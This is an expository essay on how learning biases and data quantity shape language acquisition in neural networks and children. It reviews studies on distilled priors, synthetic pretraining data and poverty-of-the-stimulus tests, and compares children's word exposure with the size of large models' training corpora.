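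In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object that favourable starting weights are not a prior. A prior keeps its influence throughout learning. After a thousand tosses, the learner built with Beta(8, 2) still has its original 8 and 2 in its counts. Starting weights only set where training begins, and further training can overwrite them. When learning from 10 or 100 strings, McCoy and Griffiths's network had gone through its examples only 6 to 15 times. Well and colleagues continued to 55 times and found that its error on new strings rose, most clearly in languages where few of the test strings had appeared in training.

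They also criticise the scoring, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. One test language consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the longest of which had 16 As, the prepared network had a perfect score but could predict where a string should end only up to 38 As. The Bayesian model had found the rule and would be right for any number. Training the network on 100,000 strings raised this limit only to 45. LSTMs can count much further, so the architecture probably wasn't the obstacle.

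These results undermine the claim that the network learned as the Bayesian model does. They weaken the comparison between the two LSTMs less, because both were scored the same way and had the same short training. The new starting weights replaced some data, but only on that measure and for a limited time.

Freezing the weights once a bias is in place prevents later training from overwriting it. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, trained a transformer on 100,000 small problems generated by a Bayesian model. In each, a hidden rule produced a few numbers, such as 60, 80, 10 and 30, and the network had to judge which other numbers the rule would produce. The researchers then froze the weights, so the network had to infer each new rule from the numbers it was given. On 51 held-out sets of numbers, its judgements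 correlated almost perfectly with the Bayesian model's (r = 0.997).

The researchers used the same task to predict people's judgements. A transformer trained only on human answers to 178 sets of numbers reached a correlation of 0.54 with people's answers to the held-back sets. A transformer trained first on problems from the Bayesian model, and then on the human answers, reached 0.81. The artificial problems therefore made up for a shortage of human data, although the researchers say that people don't acquire their biases this way.

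### One token for seventeen

Training a language model on artificial data first can also reduce the amount of ordinary text it needs. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained transformers on strings of brackets and then on English web text. In the most useful bracket language, every opening bracket had to be closed, but pairs could cross, as in "([{])}".

A model with a billion weights normally needed 1.63 billion tokens of English to reach a certain error. When first trained on about 30 million tokens of brackets, it reached the same error after 1.10 billion tokens in total. Hu and colleagues calculate that each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English.

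That rate applies only to a small amount of this language. In a smaller model, about 30 million tokens worked best, and using far more made the model worse at English. Random strings did harm, and so did strings made of a sequence and its exact copy. Strings that matched the brackets' short-range statistics but not their rule helped less than real bracket strings.

In the smaller model, starting with brackets also improved the ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, whereas starting with the same amount of extra English did not. If the two kinds of data improve different abilities, no single exchange rate between them can apply to every ability. The rate probably also depends on the architecture, since Hu and colleagues tested only transformers and chose bracket languages partly for how well transformers can learn them.

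Data with no resemblance to language can have a similar effect. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used *cellular automata*, grids of cells in which each cell repeatedly changes according to its neighbours. Each grid followed a new random rule, so a network had to infer the rule from the earlier steps to predict what came next. After training on 164 million tokens of this data, a model with three billion weights reached a given error on English up to 1.6 times as fast as a model without that training, and its final perplexity was 6% lower.

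In a separate comparison, 164 million automaton tokens prepared models better than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The models went on to train on billions of tokens of text anyway, so extra text at the start may have added little. Simpler automata were better preparation for computer code, while more complex ones were better for mathematics and web text.

It is harder to tell what a network has gained from the preparation. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) found that practice on a single formal language could help as much as practice on 5,000, if that language led the network to develop a useful mechanism, such as a counter. This suggests that McCoy and Griffiths's network may have acquired a few mechanisms rather than a preference among thousands of languages.

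A network can also learn the statistical patterns a rule produces instead of the rule itself. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2023), Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues had people and networks uncover hidden patterns on a grid of tiles. Some patterns followed a simple rule, such as symmetry, and others had similar statistics but no simple rule. People did better on the patterns with a rule. The networks did slightly better on the patterns without one, although they had been trained on each kind separately. They seem to have learned mainly the statistics of the rule-based patterns, even though the designer had put a rule into the data.

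### Architecture or diet?

An installed bias raises the problem of inherited weights again, because it comes from data but acts like built-in structure in later training.

Suppose a company released Hu's billion-weight model after the bracket stage without mentioning the brackets. Customers would find that it learned English from a third less text than its rivals, and might well credit a better design. They would be in the same position as someone watching the two coin learners.

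McCoy and Griffiths distinguish pre-training, in which a network learns things that will be useful later, from their own method, in which it learns how to learn. This describes the procedures well, since only their method directly rewards the network for learning quickly. The distinction is less helpful for classifying the results, because Hu and colleagues used ordinary next-token prediction throughout and still produced a network that learned English faster.

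A more practical approach is to state where the experiment starts. If it starts with random weights, the brackets are part of the training data, but if it starts with the prepared network, they are part of what was built in. Both descriptions are correct, but a researcher who switches between them could count the same brackets twice, or not at all. The bias in Teney and colleagues' activation curves is easier to call architecture, because the curves stayed frozen during later training, while starting weights keep changing.

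A network's history may also be easier to recover than the coin learner's. Hu and colleagues identified the parts of a network's attention that mattered most for the brackets. After the network had learned English, keeping only those parts preserved more of its ability than keeping the same number chosen at random, so the bracket stage had left a trace in the network. But the researchers knew which parts to keep because they had a copy of the network from before it learned English, and nobody has a comparable earlier copy of an adult's brain.

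### What people bring to a new task

People also learn some tasks quickly because of what they already know. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), built a simple game with familiar objects such as ladders and a key, then made versions that changed only its appearance. Some versions replaced objects with plain coloured blocks, and others made it hard to see which things were objects. People finished the original game in about two minutes, but needed more than twenty when the researchers removed several kinds of familiar cue.

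Comparing a person's first attempt at the ordinary game with an untrained network's therefore exaggerates the difference between their learning methods, because the person starts with knowledge that the network would have to acquire during the game. The experiment doesn't show where that knowledge came from. Players must have learned what a key is for, but the expectation that similar-looking things behave alike could be learned, innate or a mixture.

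Psychologists often describe such expectations as Bayesian priors. Colombo (2017), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, argues that these priors need not be innate, since a learner may have acquired them from earlier data. Nativists and empiricists both accept that some mental structure is innate, but they disagree about whether it includes knowledge of particular subjects, such as grammar or faces, or mostly general ways of learning.

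His main example is the assumption that light comes from above, which people use to tell bumps from dents by their shading. This assumption looks like a good candidate for innate knowledge. In one experiment, chickens raised in cages lit from below still behaved as if light came from above.

Colombo replies that "innate" can mean several things, and that the human evidence doesn't support two of them. If it means that a trait develops in the same way across a range of environments, the assumption that light comes from above seems too flexible. Its influence changes during childhood, and adults shifted it towards the side after touching objects that appeared to be lit from there. If "innate" means that psychology can't explain how a trait is acquired, a general learning process might explain this one, because light usually does come from above. A third meaning, that natural selection produced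 the trait, raises the separate question of whether evolution counts as experience.

The adult experiment is weaker evidence than Colombo suggests. The learner built with a Beta(8, 2) prior also changes its expectation when it sees tails, so adults' ability to revise an assumption doesn't show that they learned it. The chicken experiment was better designed to test this because it changed the animals' experience from the beginning, but its result may not apply to people.

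Colombo's case that a prior could be learned is more convincing. It relies on *hierarchical* Bayesian models, which learn at several levels at once. A learner that has tossed hundreds of coins from one mint, and found that most land heads about 80% of the time, might start with a prior like Beta(8, 2) for a new coin from that mint before tossing it. Someone who had seen the learner only with this coin might conclude that the prior was innate. The built-in part could be much more general, such as an expectation that coins from the same mint will resemble each other.

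## What do poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments establish?

A learner that has tossed hundreds of coins can seem to have been born with its expectations about the next one. Children learning grammar present the same puzzle, because they come to follow rules for which they seem to have heard almost no evidence. Since the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky has argued from this *poverty of the stimulus* that children must be born with part of this knowledge.

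The usual example is the English yes/no question, which McCoy and colleagues' networks also had to learn. Simple pairs such as "The boy is smiling" and "Is the boy smiling?" fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, distinguish the two rules with the sentence "The boy who is smiling is happy". The main-clause rule produces "Is the boy who is smiling happy?", while the first-auxiliary rule produces "Is the boy who smiling is happy?"

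Pearl (2021), in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, breaks the argument into four steps. For yes/no questions they are:

1. Children have the speech around them to learn the rule from.
2. That speech fits both rules, because questions that would decide between them are too rare.
3. Children settle on the main-clause rule anyway.
4. So they already had some knowledge or ability that favoured it.

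Much of the dispute has been about how rare the deciding questions are. Chomsky suggested in 1971 that a person could go through life without hearing one. In *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, Pullum and Scholz (2002) examined four standard examples of the argument and concluded that none held up. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) searched a collection of text meant to resemble what children hear. They flagged 0.22% of its sentences, about 3,000 in ten million words, as possible evidence for the main-clause rule, though the search deliberately erred on the side of flagging too many.

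Children also make more mistakes with these questions than the argument might lead one to expect. In a 1987 experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, children under about four and a half formed 38% of them correctly, and older children 80%. But the children apparently didn't make the mistakes that would result from using the first-auxiliary rule, such as "Is the boy who smiling is happy?"

### Some bias, a bias for language, an innate bias

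Pearl concludes only that children have prior knowledge or abilities. Yang and colleagues set out a version of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument with nearly the same premises, but its conclusion is that learners need "domain-specific, linguistic biases". This conclusion is much stronger, and the premises about children and their input don't support it by themselves.

If the data fit two rules and a learner reliably picks one, some bias must explain the choice. This follows from underdetermination alone, so it holds for any learner and doesn't show what the bias is like. Margolis and Laurence (2013), in *In Defense of Nativism*, discuss the objection that people learn what a curry is from a few examples, yet nobody thinks they need a special mechanism for curry. They reply that the argument depends on children going beyond their evidence in ways that no general-purpose learning system could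 explain, not just on their going beyond it.

That extra premise needs its own defence. The usual one is that a general-purpose learner would prefer the simpler rule, and that "move the first auxiliary" is simpler because it doesn't require the learner to divide sentences into phrases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (2012), this leaves two possibilities: either the child's general learning system is more powerful than empiricists had assumed, or the child has innate information about language.

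Perfors and colleagues studied the more powerful learner. They argue that a child learns the rule for questions as part of a grammar for everything she hears, and that phrases may help to account for sentences other than questions. They had an idealised Bayesian learner compare whole grammars, some built on nested phrases and some on sequences of words, against a sample of speech to children. The learner could infer that English has nested phrases without a built-in preference for them. But it had to be able to represent such grammars from the start, which is a lot to build in. Perfors and colleagues argue that this ability needn't be specific to language, since people also use tree-like structures to think about families and organisations.

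The claim that the bias is innate needs yet another premise, because a prior can come from earlier learning, as Pearl and Colombo both stress. A four-year-old could have picked up the idea of a noun phrase from ordinary statements and then applied it to questions. That would be a bias about language, but a learned one. Berwick et al. (2011), whose authors include Chomsky, likewise list innate factors specific to one domain separately from innate factors that are general. The possibilities look like this:

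| | Specific to language | General |
|---|---|---|
| Innate | An expectation that grammar works on phrases | A preference for simple explanations |
| Learned | Noun phrases picked up from statements | A habit of sorting things into nested groups |

Underdetermination is compatible with all four.

### Evidence that isn't an example

A question such as "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" is *direct* evidence for the main-clause rule, because the rule can produce it and the alternative can't. *Indirect* evidence bears on the rule only through inference. Evidence can also be *negative*, showing the learner what speakers don't say. Parents rarely correct grammar explicitly, and children seem to ignore the corrections they get. But a parent may answer a child's "I saw this penguin did what" with "Right, you saw what this penguin did". Pearl counts this as indirect negative evidence, since the child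 has to realise that the parent was replacing the child's sentence, not adding another.

Even sentences that fit two rules can favour one of them. Pearl discusses a learner who is unsure whether English always puts "what" at the front of its clause or only allows it there. "What did this penguin do?" fits either rule. But if speakers following the optional rule would leave "what" in its original place half the time, the probability of hearing ten fronted questions in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, under that rule and 1 under the strict rule. After hearing ten such questions, a Bayesian learner who began with even odds would favour the strict rule by more than a thousand to one. The learner still has a bias, since it assumes that what it hears is a fair sample of what the grammar allows, but that assumption isn't specific to language.

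Counting direct examples in a transcript can't settle whether the stimulus is poor. In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) point out that a learner might manage without any direct examples by using other sentences, or might hear several and dismiss them as noise. The alternative is to train a learner, such as a neural network, on the whole transcript and see what it does.

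### Ten million words, with the examples taken out

Yang and colleagues built *PoSH-Bench* to run this test on four parts of English grammar. It contains 4,500 pairs of sentences. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence, so guessing scores 50%.

| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Can the man the boy did see explain? | Did the man the boy see can explain? |
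| Islands (phrases that a question word can't move out of) | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding (whom "herself" can refer to) | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| *Wanna* (when "want to" can shrink) | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

The researchers trained models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. At the three smaller sizes, about three-quarters of the text was transcribed speech, including film subtitles and conversations with children, and the rest was simple writing. For each of these sizes, they made one version of the text without the direct evidence for question formation and binding, and another with that evidence put back at its natural rate. For each phenomenon, they checked 1,000 sentences in the filtered text that were likely to contain such evidence, and found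 none for question formation and six for binding.

They trained transformers and LSTMs with three random seeds each. They also trained a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four using counts of word sequences. These are the scores without the direct evidence:

| Model and training text | Islands | Questions | Binding | *Wanna* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 10 million words | 68.2% | 55.7% | 52.8% | 77.7% | 63.6% |
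| LSTM, 10 million words | 74.7% | 53.4% | 49.8% | 65.3% | 60.8% |
| 5-gram, 10 million words | 58.3% | 60.7% | 45.3% | 77.4% | 60.4% |
| Transformer, 50 million words | 72.2% | 53.8% | 65.1% | 84.9% | 69.0% |
| LSTM, 50 million words | 82.9% | 45.8% | 55.4% | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| 5-gram, 50 million words | 61.4% | 56.9% | 43.1% | 74.6% | 59.0% |

At 10 million words, the transformer scored significantly above chance in every category. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone, which would be a serious problem for the claim that children need innate grammar.

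The 5-gram model's results make this conclusion doubtful for questions. It doesn't represent main clauses and uses at most five words at a time, yet it did better on question formation than either network at both sizes. The pairs must therefore contain clues in short runs of words, so the transformer's score of 55.7% doesn't show that it learned anything about clauses. The evidence is stronger for islands and binding, where the transformer beat the 5-gram model by 11 and 22 points at 50 million words, but these averages hide some failures. At 10 million words, the transformer scored 94% on one type of island and 37% on another. On the harder binding pairs, such as those about "the girl's dad", it still scored 50% after 50 million words. A rule that matches "herself" to the nearest noun often solves the easier pairs, such as the one about the boy and the girl.

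The results for LSTMs are weaker than Yang and colleagues describe. They write that LSTMs are consistently above chance from 50 million words upwards, but in their table the LSTM scores 45.8% on question formation at that size, significantly below chance, and 45.1% with 100 million words of the unfiltered text. LSTMs scored significantly above chance in all four categories only when trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia.

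Putting the direct evidence back made little difference. The transformer's score on question formation went from 55.7% to 55.0% at 10 million words and from 53.8% to 54.1% at 50 million. Its score on binding went from 52.8% to 53.4% at 10 million and from 65.1% to 62.1% at 50 million. For binding at 50 million words, where the network did fairly well without the rare examples Chomsky and his critics argued about, it is plausible that those examples don't matter because learners rely on indirect evidence. For questions, the network was close to chance with or without the examples, so it may have been unable to use them.

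More text of the same kind didn't help with questions either. The transformer scored 51.9% after training on 100 million words. GPT-2, which has the same architecture but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7%. The architecture can evidently learn more about these questions, but it seems to need far more text than a child hears.

Children also improve faster on binding. In one study their scores rose from 57.5% at about age four to 89.4% at about six, while the networks reached only about 75% after 100 million words. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the children's tests were quite different from the networks' task of choosing the more probable of two sentences, but the children clearly improved faster.

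To see whether some extra bias would close the gap, Yang and colleagues modified small transformers in three ways and trained them on 10 million words. The first modification was training on strings of brackets beforehand, as Hu and colleagues had done. The second was pushing the model's attention to follow each sentence's grammatical tree. The third was starting with a short memory that lengthened during training, based on the theory that children learn grammar more easily because they can't remember much at once. The grammatical trees gave the best results on three broader tests of grammar, but on PoSH-Bench they helped mainly with questions and binding, while brackets combined with a short memory helped with islands. No modification helped consistently. Yang and colleagues tried only one version of each idea, so a different implementation might do better.

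### Word order without examples

PoSH-Bench is one of a growing number of studies that filter a network's training text. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, by Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), reviews earlier studies, which found that networks can learn about rare constructions, such as "a lovely three weeks", without seeing them. The networks seem to learn about them from related, more common constructions.

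Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld's own experiment copies one that psychologists have run on people. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". This order follows the meaning, since "fluffy" describes the dogs and "two" counts the fluffy dogs. About 82% of languages in one large sample have orders that follow the meaning. When psychologists teach people an invented language using only phrases with one modifier, then ask for phrases with two, people tend to choose an order that follows the meaning.

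To put networks in a similar position, the researchers searched 100 million tokens of Wikipedia for sentences in which a noun had more than one modifier among demonstratives ("these"), numbers and adjectives. They replaced each of the 148,367 sentences they found with versions in which every noun had at most one such modifier. They trained transformers of three sizes on the edited text, with five seeds each, and tested them on 150 pairs of phrases. The networks preferred the order that follows the meaning in 76%, 73% and 70% of pairs, from the smallest model to the largest.

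One theory is that learners put adjectives next to the noun because adjectives have the strongest statistical ties to nouns. Adjectives did have stronger ties in this text, but the ties predicted the networks' choices in only 52% to 54% of cases. Some other indirect evidence may have survived the filter, which kept phrases like "the two dogs" because the researchers didn't count "the" as a modifier. A network that treats "these" much like "the" could infer "these two dogs" from such phrases. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same inference would work equally well for "these fluffy dogs", yet the networks' preference for demonstratives before adjectives was their weakest.

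People show their strongest preference in that case. So although the networks reached a human-like rule overall, the pattern of preference strengths suggests that they didn't reach it the way people do.

### The nativist reply

Lan and colleagues accept that networks can help measure how much could be learned from a text, but argue that the tests have been too easy. They were responding to Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, who had found that several networks respect islands and concluded that a learner without any bias for language could acquire such rules. Lan and colleagues turned to exceptions to these rules. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is unacceptable because "who" has been moved out of an island. Without "you", the sentence is acceptable and means that talking to this person is going to annoy the same person. Linguists call the gap after "talking to" *parasitic*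 because it depends on the second gap, after "annoy".

The researchers generated 8,064 sets of such sentences and measured each model's *surprisal* at the word that decides the matter. Surprisal is S(w) = −log P(w), so a less probable word has a higher surprisal. For the example above, they calculated

Δ = S(you) − S(soon)

A positive Δ means that the model correctly predicts "soon". GPT-3 did best of the seven models, getting 40.9% of the sentences right, and none of the others got more than 18.1%. A model could fail this test just because "you" is a common word, so the researchers added an easier one. They calculated Δ again for sentences that begin "I know that John's talking to Mary", where "you" is correct, and checked only whether Δ was higher after "who" than after "that". GPT-3 and another very large model did well on this test. But the researchers estimate that GPT-3's training text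 would take a person over 10,000 years to hear. A transformer trained on about eight years' worth of Wikipedia scored 14.4%.

That failure may be due to the network rather than its training text. To test this, Lan and colleagues kept the architecture the same and retrained the transformer on the same text with a small number of simple parasitic-gap sentences added. Its score on the less strict test rose from 14.4% to 65.5%. On sentences with a similar exception, such as "I know who John met recently and is going to hug soon", that score rose from 56.7% to 97.2%. They infer that the network could have learned the pattern, but the original text contained too little evidence of it.

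This is a better argument than pointing to a failure alone, but it is fairly fragile. The result comes from one random seed, and on the stricter test the network still got only 5.3% of parasitic gaps right. It also shows only that Wikipedia was too poor for this transformer, not for every learner without a bias for language. Text that is too poor for one learner can be rich enough for another, just as McCoy and colleagues' networks learned different rules from the same sentences. Lan and colleagues call their conclusion tentative and acknowledge that a better general learner might find evidence that their network missed.

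Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025) question the test sentences in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*. They point out that "John's talking to" can also mean "John is talking to", in which case the phrase is not an island. Dropping the ambiguous sentences raised GPT-2's score on the strict test only from 5.6% to 7.0%. With new sentences such as "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon", the score rose to 60%. However, there were only ten sets of new sentences, and they always used a name such as "Anna" where the old ones often had "you". Because "you" is so common, that change alone could have made the strict test easier.

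Larger models do better still. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's judgements of English parasitic gaps were nearly perfect. This shows that a network can learn the pattern from enough text, which Lan and colleagues never denied. But GPT-2 and GPT-4 were both trained on far more words than a child hears, so neither result shows that children could learn the pattern without a special bias.

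### What a network's success or failure can show

The claim that children need a bias for language implies that no general-purpose learner would find the right rule from a child's input. One clear success would refute this claim, but it could not be proved by any number of failures, because another learner might still succeed. A network's success is therefore far more informative than its failure, provided that the network is a general-purpose learner, its input is no richer than a child's, and it learns what the child learns.

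No result so far clearly meets all these conditions. PoSH-Bench comes closest on input, but the networks learned much less than children do. It is also hard to be sure that a network is neutral about language, a worry that *Some thoughts on Lan et al. 2024* (2025) also raises. Engineers have spent decades keeping the designs that work well on text. Lan and colleagues defend their reading of failure by arguing that any hidden bias is therefore more likely to help with grammar than to hurt. But this also makes success less impressive, because it may be due to a bias that suits language.

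If a network did meet all the conditions, it would show that one non-human bias is enough, but not which bias children use. Two learners can give the same answers for different reasons, as McCoy and colleagues found when a network that usually formed questions correctly got every verb wrong in the tense task.

Children's mistakes are better evidence about their biases. Margolis and Laurence describe a stage at which some English-speaking children say things like "What do you think what Cookie Monster eats?" but not "Which Smurf do you think which Smurf is wearing roller skates?" or "Who do you want who to win?" Their parents say none of these. German, however, allows a second question word in sentences like the first and forbids repeating a whole phrase as in the second. It is hard to see how children could copy this pattern from English. Effort might explain why they avoid repeating long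 phrases, but not why they also avoid the short "who to win". If a network learned adult English from ten million words without passing through this stage, it would show that English can be learned that way, but also give us reason to doubt that children do so.

Researchers can control what an animal experiences. Margolis and Laurence cite an experiment in which squirrels grew up without other squirrels or any solid objects to handle. When given nuts, they tried to dig holes in a bare floor and then made the motions of patting down earth. No general learning system could have extracted that routine from what the squirrels had experienced. Researchers can't raise a child without exposure to relative clauses, and if they train a network without them, they learn about the network rather than about children.

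### Nativism and empiricism in machines

Empiricists and nativists both accept some innate structure. For Margolis and Laurence, they disagree about whether learning depends on a few general systems or on many specialised ones, so starting with random weights and learning from data is not enough to make a network an empiricist learner. By this standard, an ordinary transformer is close to the empiricist end of the spectrum, because the same design can learn from English, photographs or cellular automata. Yang and colleagues moved their transformer a little towards the nativist end by making its attention follow grammatical trees.

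Dupre (2021), in *Empiricism, syntax, and ontogeny*, calls a trait innate to the extent that we can explain its structure without mentioning information taken from the environment. He thinks the number of systems doesn't capture this. He imagines one machine that finds patterns in strings of letters and another that repeats the first letter it receives. Given "ababab", the first produces "ababab" and the second "aaaaaa". The input causes both outputs, but only the first output takes its structure from the input. Dupre adds that a general bias, such as a preference for regular rules, wouldn't make language innate in the sense that matters to linguists. On his account, a transformer's knowledge of English is mostly not innate, even though the transformer needed biases to acquire it.

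Both accounts depend on when one takes the system's experience to begin. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro propose that training a language model is more like very fast evolution in an environment made of text than like learning. If they are right, the trained weights are the model's innate endowment and its experience begins with the first prompt. GPT-4 would then be a thoroughly nativist system, with detailed innate knowledge of English. Its success with parasitic gaps would not be evidence about what a child could learn from scratch, because GPT-4 would not have learned them from experience.

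## How much experience does a human receive, and does evolution count as part of it?

Most comparisons between people and language models treat training as experience, not evolution, and measure the training text against the words a person hears while growing up. Those words are hard to count, because researchers have to extrapolate from samples of the speech around children.

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children hear 100,000 to a million words a month, or 6 to 60 million by age five. By age 20 the range is about 30 million to 400 million, and the top figure includes two or three books a week. Yang and colleagues list two other ranges for age five, 10 to 35 million and 15 to 55 million. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in four years. The newest estimate, in Frank's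 *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), is 1,537 words an hour, or about 34 million by age five. For adolescents, researchers often use a round 100 million, which fits the rate of 10 million words a year in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023).

Few developers of leading models publish a comparable figure. The Chinese company Moonshot did not disclose how many tokens it used for its Kimi K3 model, according to Tencent Technology (2026). But DeepSeek (2026), another Chinese company, reports training the larger of its two V4 models on 33 trillion tokens.

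Reading time makes these numbers easier to compare. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through 240,000 words a day. With three quarters of a word per token, 30 trillion tokens would take

(30 × 10¹² × 0.75) / (250 × 60 × 16 × 365) ≈ 257,000 years

The same reader would need less than five years for the most language that Frank thinks a 20-year-old is likely to have met.

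| Language | Words | Time to read |
|---|---|---|
| By age five, low estimate | 6 million | 25 days |
| By age five, 2026 estimate | 34 million | 5 months |
| By age five, high estimate | 60 million | 8 months |
| By early adolescence | 100 million | 14 months |
| By age 20, high estimate | 400 million | 4.6 years |
| DeepSeek's larger V4 model | 25 trillion | 283,000 years |

DeepSeek's model therefore received about 700,000 times as many words as a typical five-year-old and 60,000 times as many as a very well-read 20-year-old. These ratios are rough because they convert tokens to words at an average rate for English, and the training text also includes code and other languages. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the gap at close to a millionfold. He assumes a person receives about 200 million tokens by adulthood, so a millionfold gap would require a corpus of 200 trillion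 tokens, which is in the upper part of his range for leading models. DeepSeek's corpus is about 165,000 times as large as his figure for a person.

### A word at one and a word at three

These counts treat every word as equally useful, which seems to be wrong for children. Frank's 2026 paper analyses parents' reports of the words spoken by 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to

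t^κ

where t is the child's age. If each word a child heard added the same amount of evidence, κ would be 1. Frank's estimates ran from 10.6 to 13.3.

Suppose a child has an even chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months. A κ of 1 would raise the chance to 55% by 24 months, while a κ of 10.6 would raise it to 87%. Frank also trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and measured how quickly they learned individual words. The models' κ stayed close to 1, so they showed no such acceleration.

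Some of the children's acceleration may come from getting better at talking, since parents reported what their children said and not everything they understood. Frank suggests that children may also use the language they already know to learn more from new sentences, or that their memory and processing speed may improve as they mature. Maturation complicates the comparison with machines, because an architecture is supposed to stay fixed during training, whereas a child's brain changes while she learns, partly on an inherited timetable.

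### Counting sight, sound and touch

Children also see, hear and touch the things that people talk about. Patel estimates that counting this sensory information would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. That would shrink the gap with DeepSeek's corpus from a factor of 165,000 to a factor of hundreds or thousands.

But there is no standard way to convert vision into tokens. One common design for image models cuts a small picture into 196 patches and treats each patch as a token. If a person's eyes delivered one such picture per second, 18 years of waking life would produce about 74 billion tokens, which is consistent with Patel's estimate. At 24 pictures per second, the frame rate of film, the total would be 1.8 trillion. Sharper pictures would raise it further, and we can't determine the correct picture size or rate from the eye itself.

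Counting bits avoids the choice of patches but raises a similar problem. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that a four-year-old has taken in far more data than the largest language models. He assumed 16,000 waking hours, two million optic nerve fibres and ten bytes per second in each fibre. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Koch, McLean and colleagues used recordings from guinea pig retinas to estimate a much lower rate, about ten million bits per second from one human retina. Zheng and Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), instead estimated how much information people can act on when they type, play games or solve puzzles, and got about ten bits per second.

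The table multiplies each rate by LeCun's 16,000 hours and compares the total with DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, which take up 66 terabytes if each token takes two bytes.

| What is counted | Bits per second | Total by age four | Compared with DeepSeek's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both optic nerves, LeCun's rate | 160 million | 1,150 terabytes | 17 times as much |
| One retina, Koch's rate | 10 million | 72 terabytes | About the same |
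| Information people act on | 10 | 72 megabytes | About a millionth |

A child receives far more data than the model or far less, depending on which signal we count. The larger totals include a lot of repetition, because a child who stares at a wall for a minute receives hundreds of millions of bits and learns very little from most of them. Text is also repetitive, but less so. Many current models also train on images and video, which a full comparison would have to include in the model's total.

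### Growing up without sight or hearing

Patel doubts that the senses explain the gap at all. He argues that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the extra billions of sensory tokens can't be what makes people intelligent. Yang and colleagues defend training their models on text alone with a narrower version of this argument, pointing out that blind children learn language without visual input.

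By most estimates, sight supplies most of the bits that the senses deliver. A child born blind therefore receives much less data, yet her ability to learn is little reduced. This is strong evidence that bits are a poor measure of experience, but weaker evidence that sensory experience doesn't matter. A blind child still handles objects, moves around a room, and hears a voice respond when she speaks, so hearing and touch may teach her much of what sighted children learn by looking.

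People who are both deaf and blind are a harder test, and some of them have learned language through touch. The best-known, Helen Keller, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Later, her teacher spelled words into one of her hands while water ran over the other, so even then she was not learning from words alone.

Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This is doubtful, because sign languages are full languages and signers express ideas about as fast as speakers do, so a deaf child in a signing family may receive plenty of language. Deaf children who first encounter a sign language late often have lasting difficulties with its grammar, which suggests that early input matters a lot.

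Frank's 2023 paper provides better evidence that people can manage with little language. Children at the bottom of his range hear about a tenth as much language as those at the top, yet they can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. This suggests that the exact number of words children hear doesn't limit their reasoning, although a tenfold difference is much smaller than the gap between people and models.

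### Pretraining as "crappy evolution"

The comparison may leave out most of what people have learned, because some of that learning happened through natural selection before they were born. Frank lists this as one of three possible explanations of the gap, along with sensory experience and social interaction. Selection might have given infants some knowledge of objects and other people, or only a brain that acquires such knowledge quickly.

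In his post *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called pretraining "our crappy evolution." He argued that a network with billions of weights needs some way to avoid starting from nothing, and that engineers won't rerun evolution but can train on a great many internet documents. In an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he gave the example of a zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of being born. It has had no time to learn this, so the ability must come from somewhere else.

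Patel objected that the genome is too small to contain a trained brain. He argued that evolution must have found a method of learning, and that the knowledge comes later. Karpathy largely agreed, but said that pretraining both fills a network with facts and builds circuits that let it learn from its prompt. He would like to remove much of the factual knowledge and keep those circuits, which are the part of pretraining most like what Patel thinks evolution supplied.

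### What fits in a genome

Patel says the human genome is three gigabytes. But each of its three billion letters has four possible values and so needs only two bits, which makes the total 750 megabytes. Kimi K3's 2.78 trillion weights take up 5.56 terabytes at two bytes each, over 7,000 times as much as the genome.

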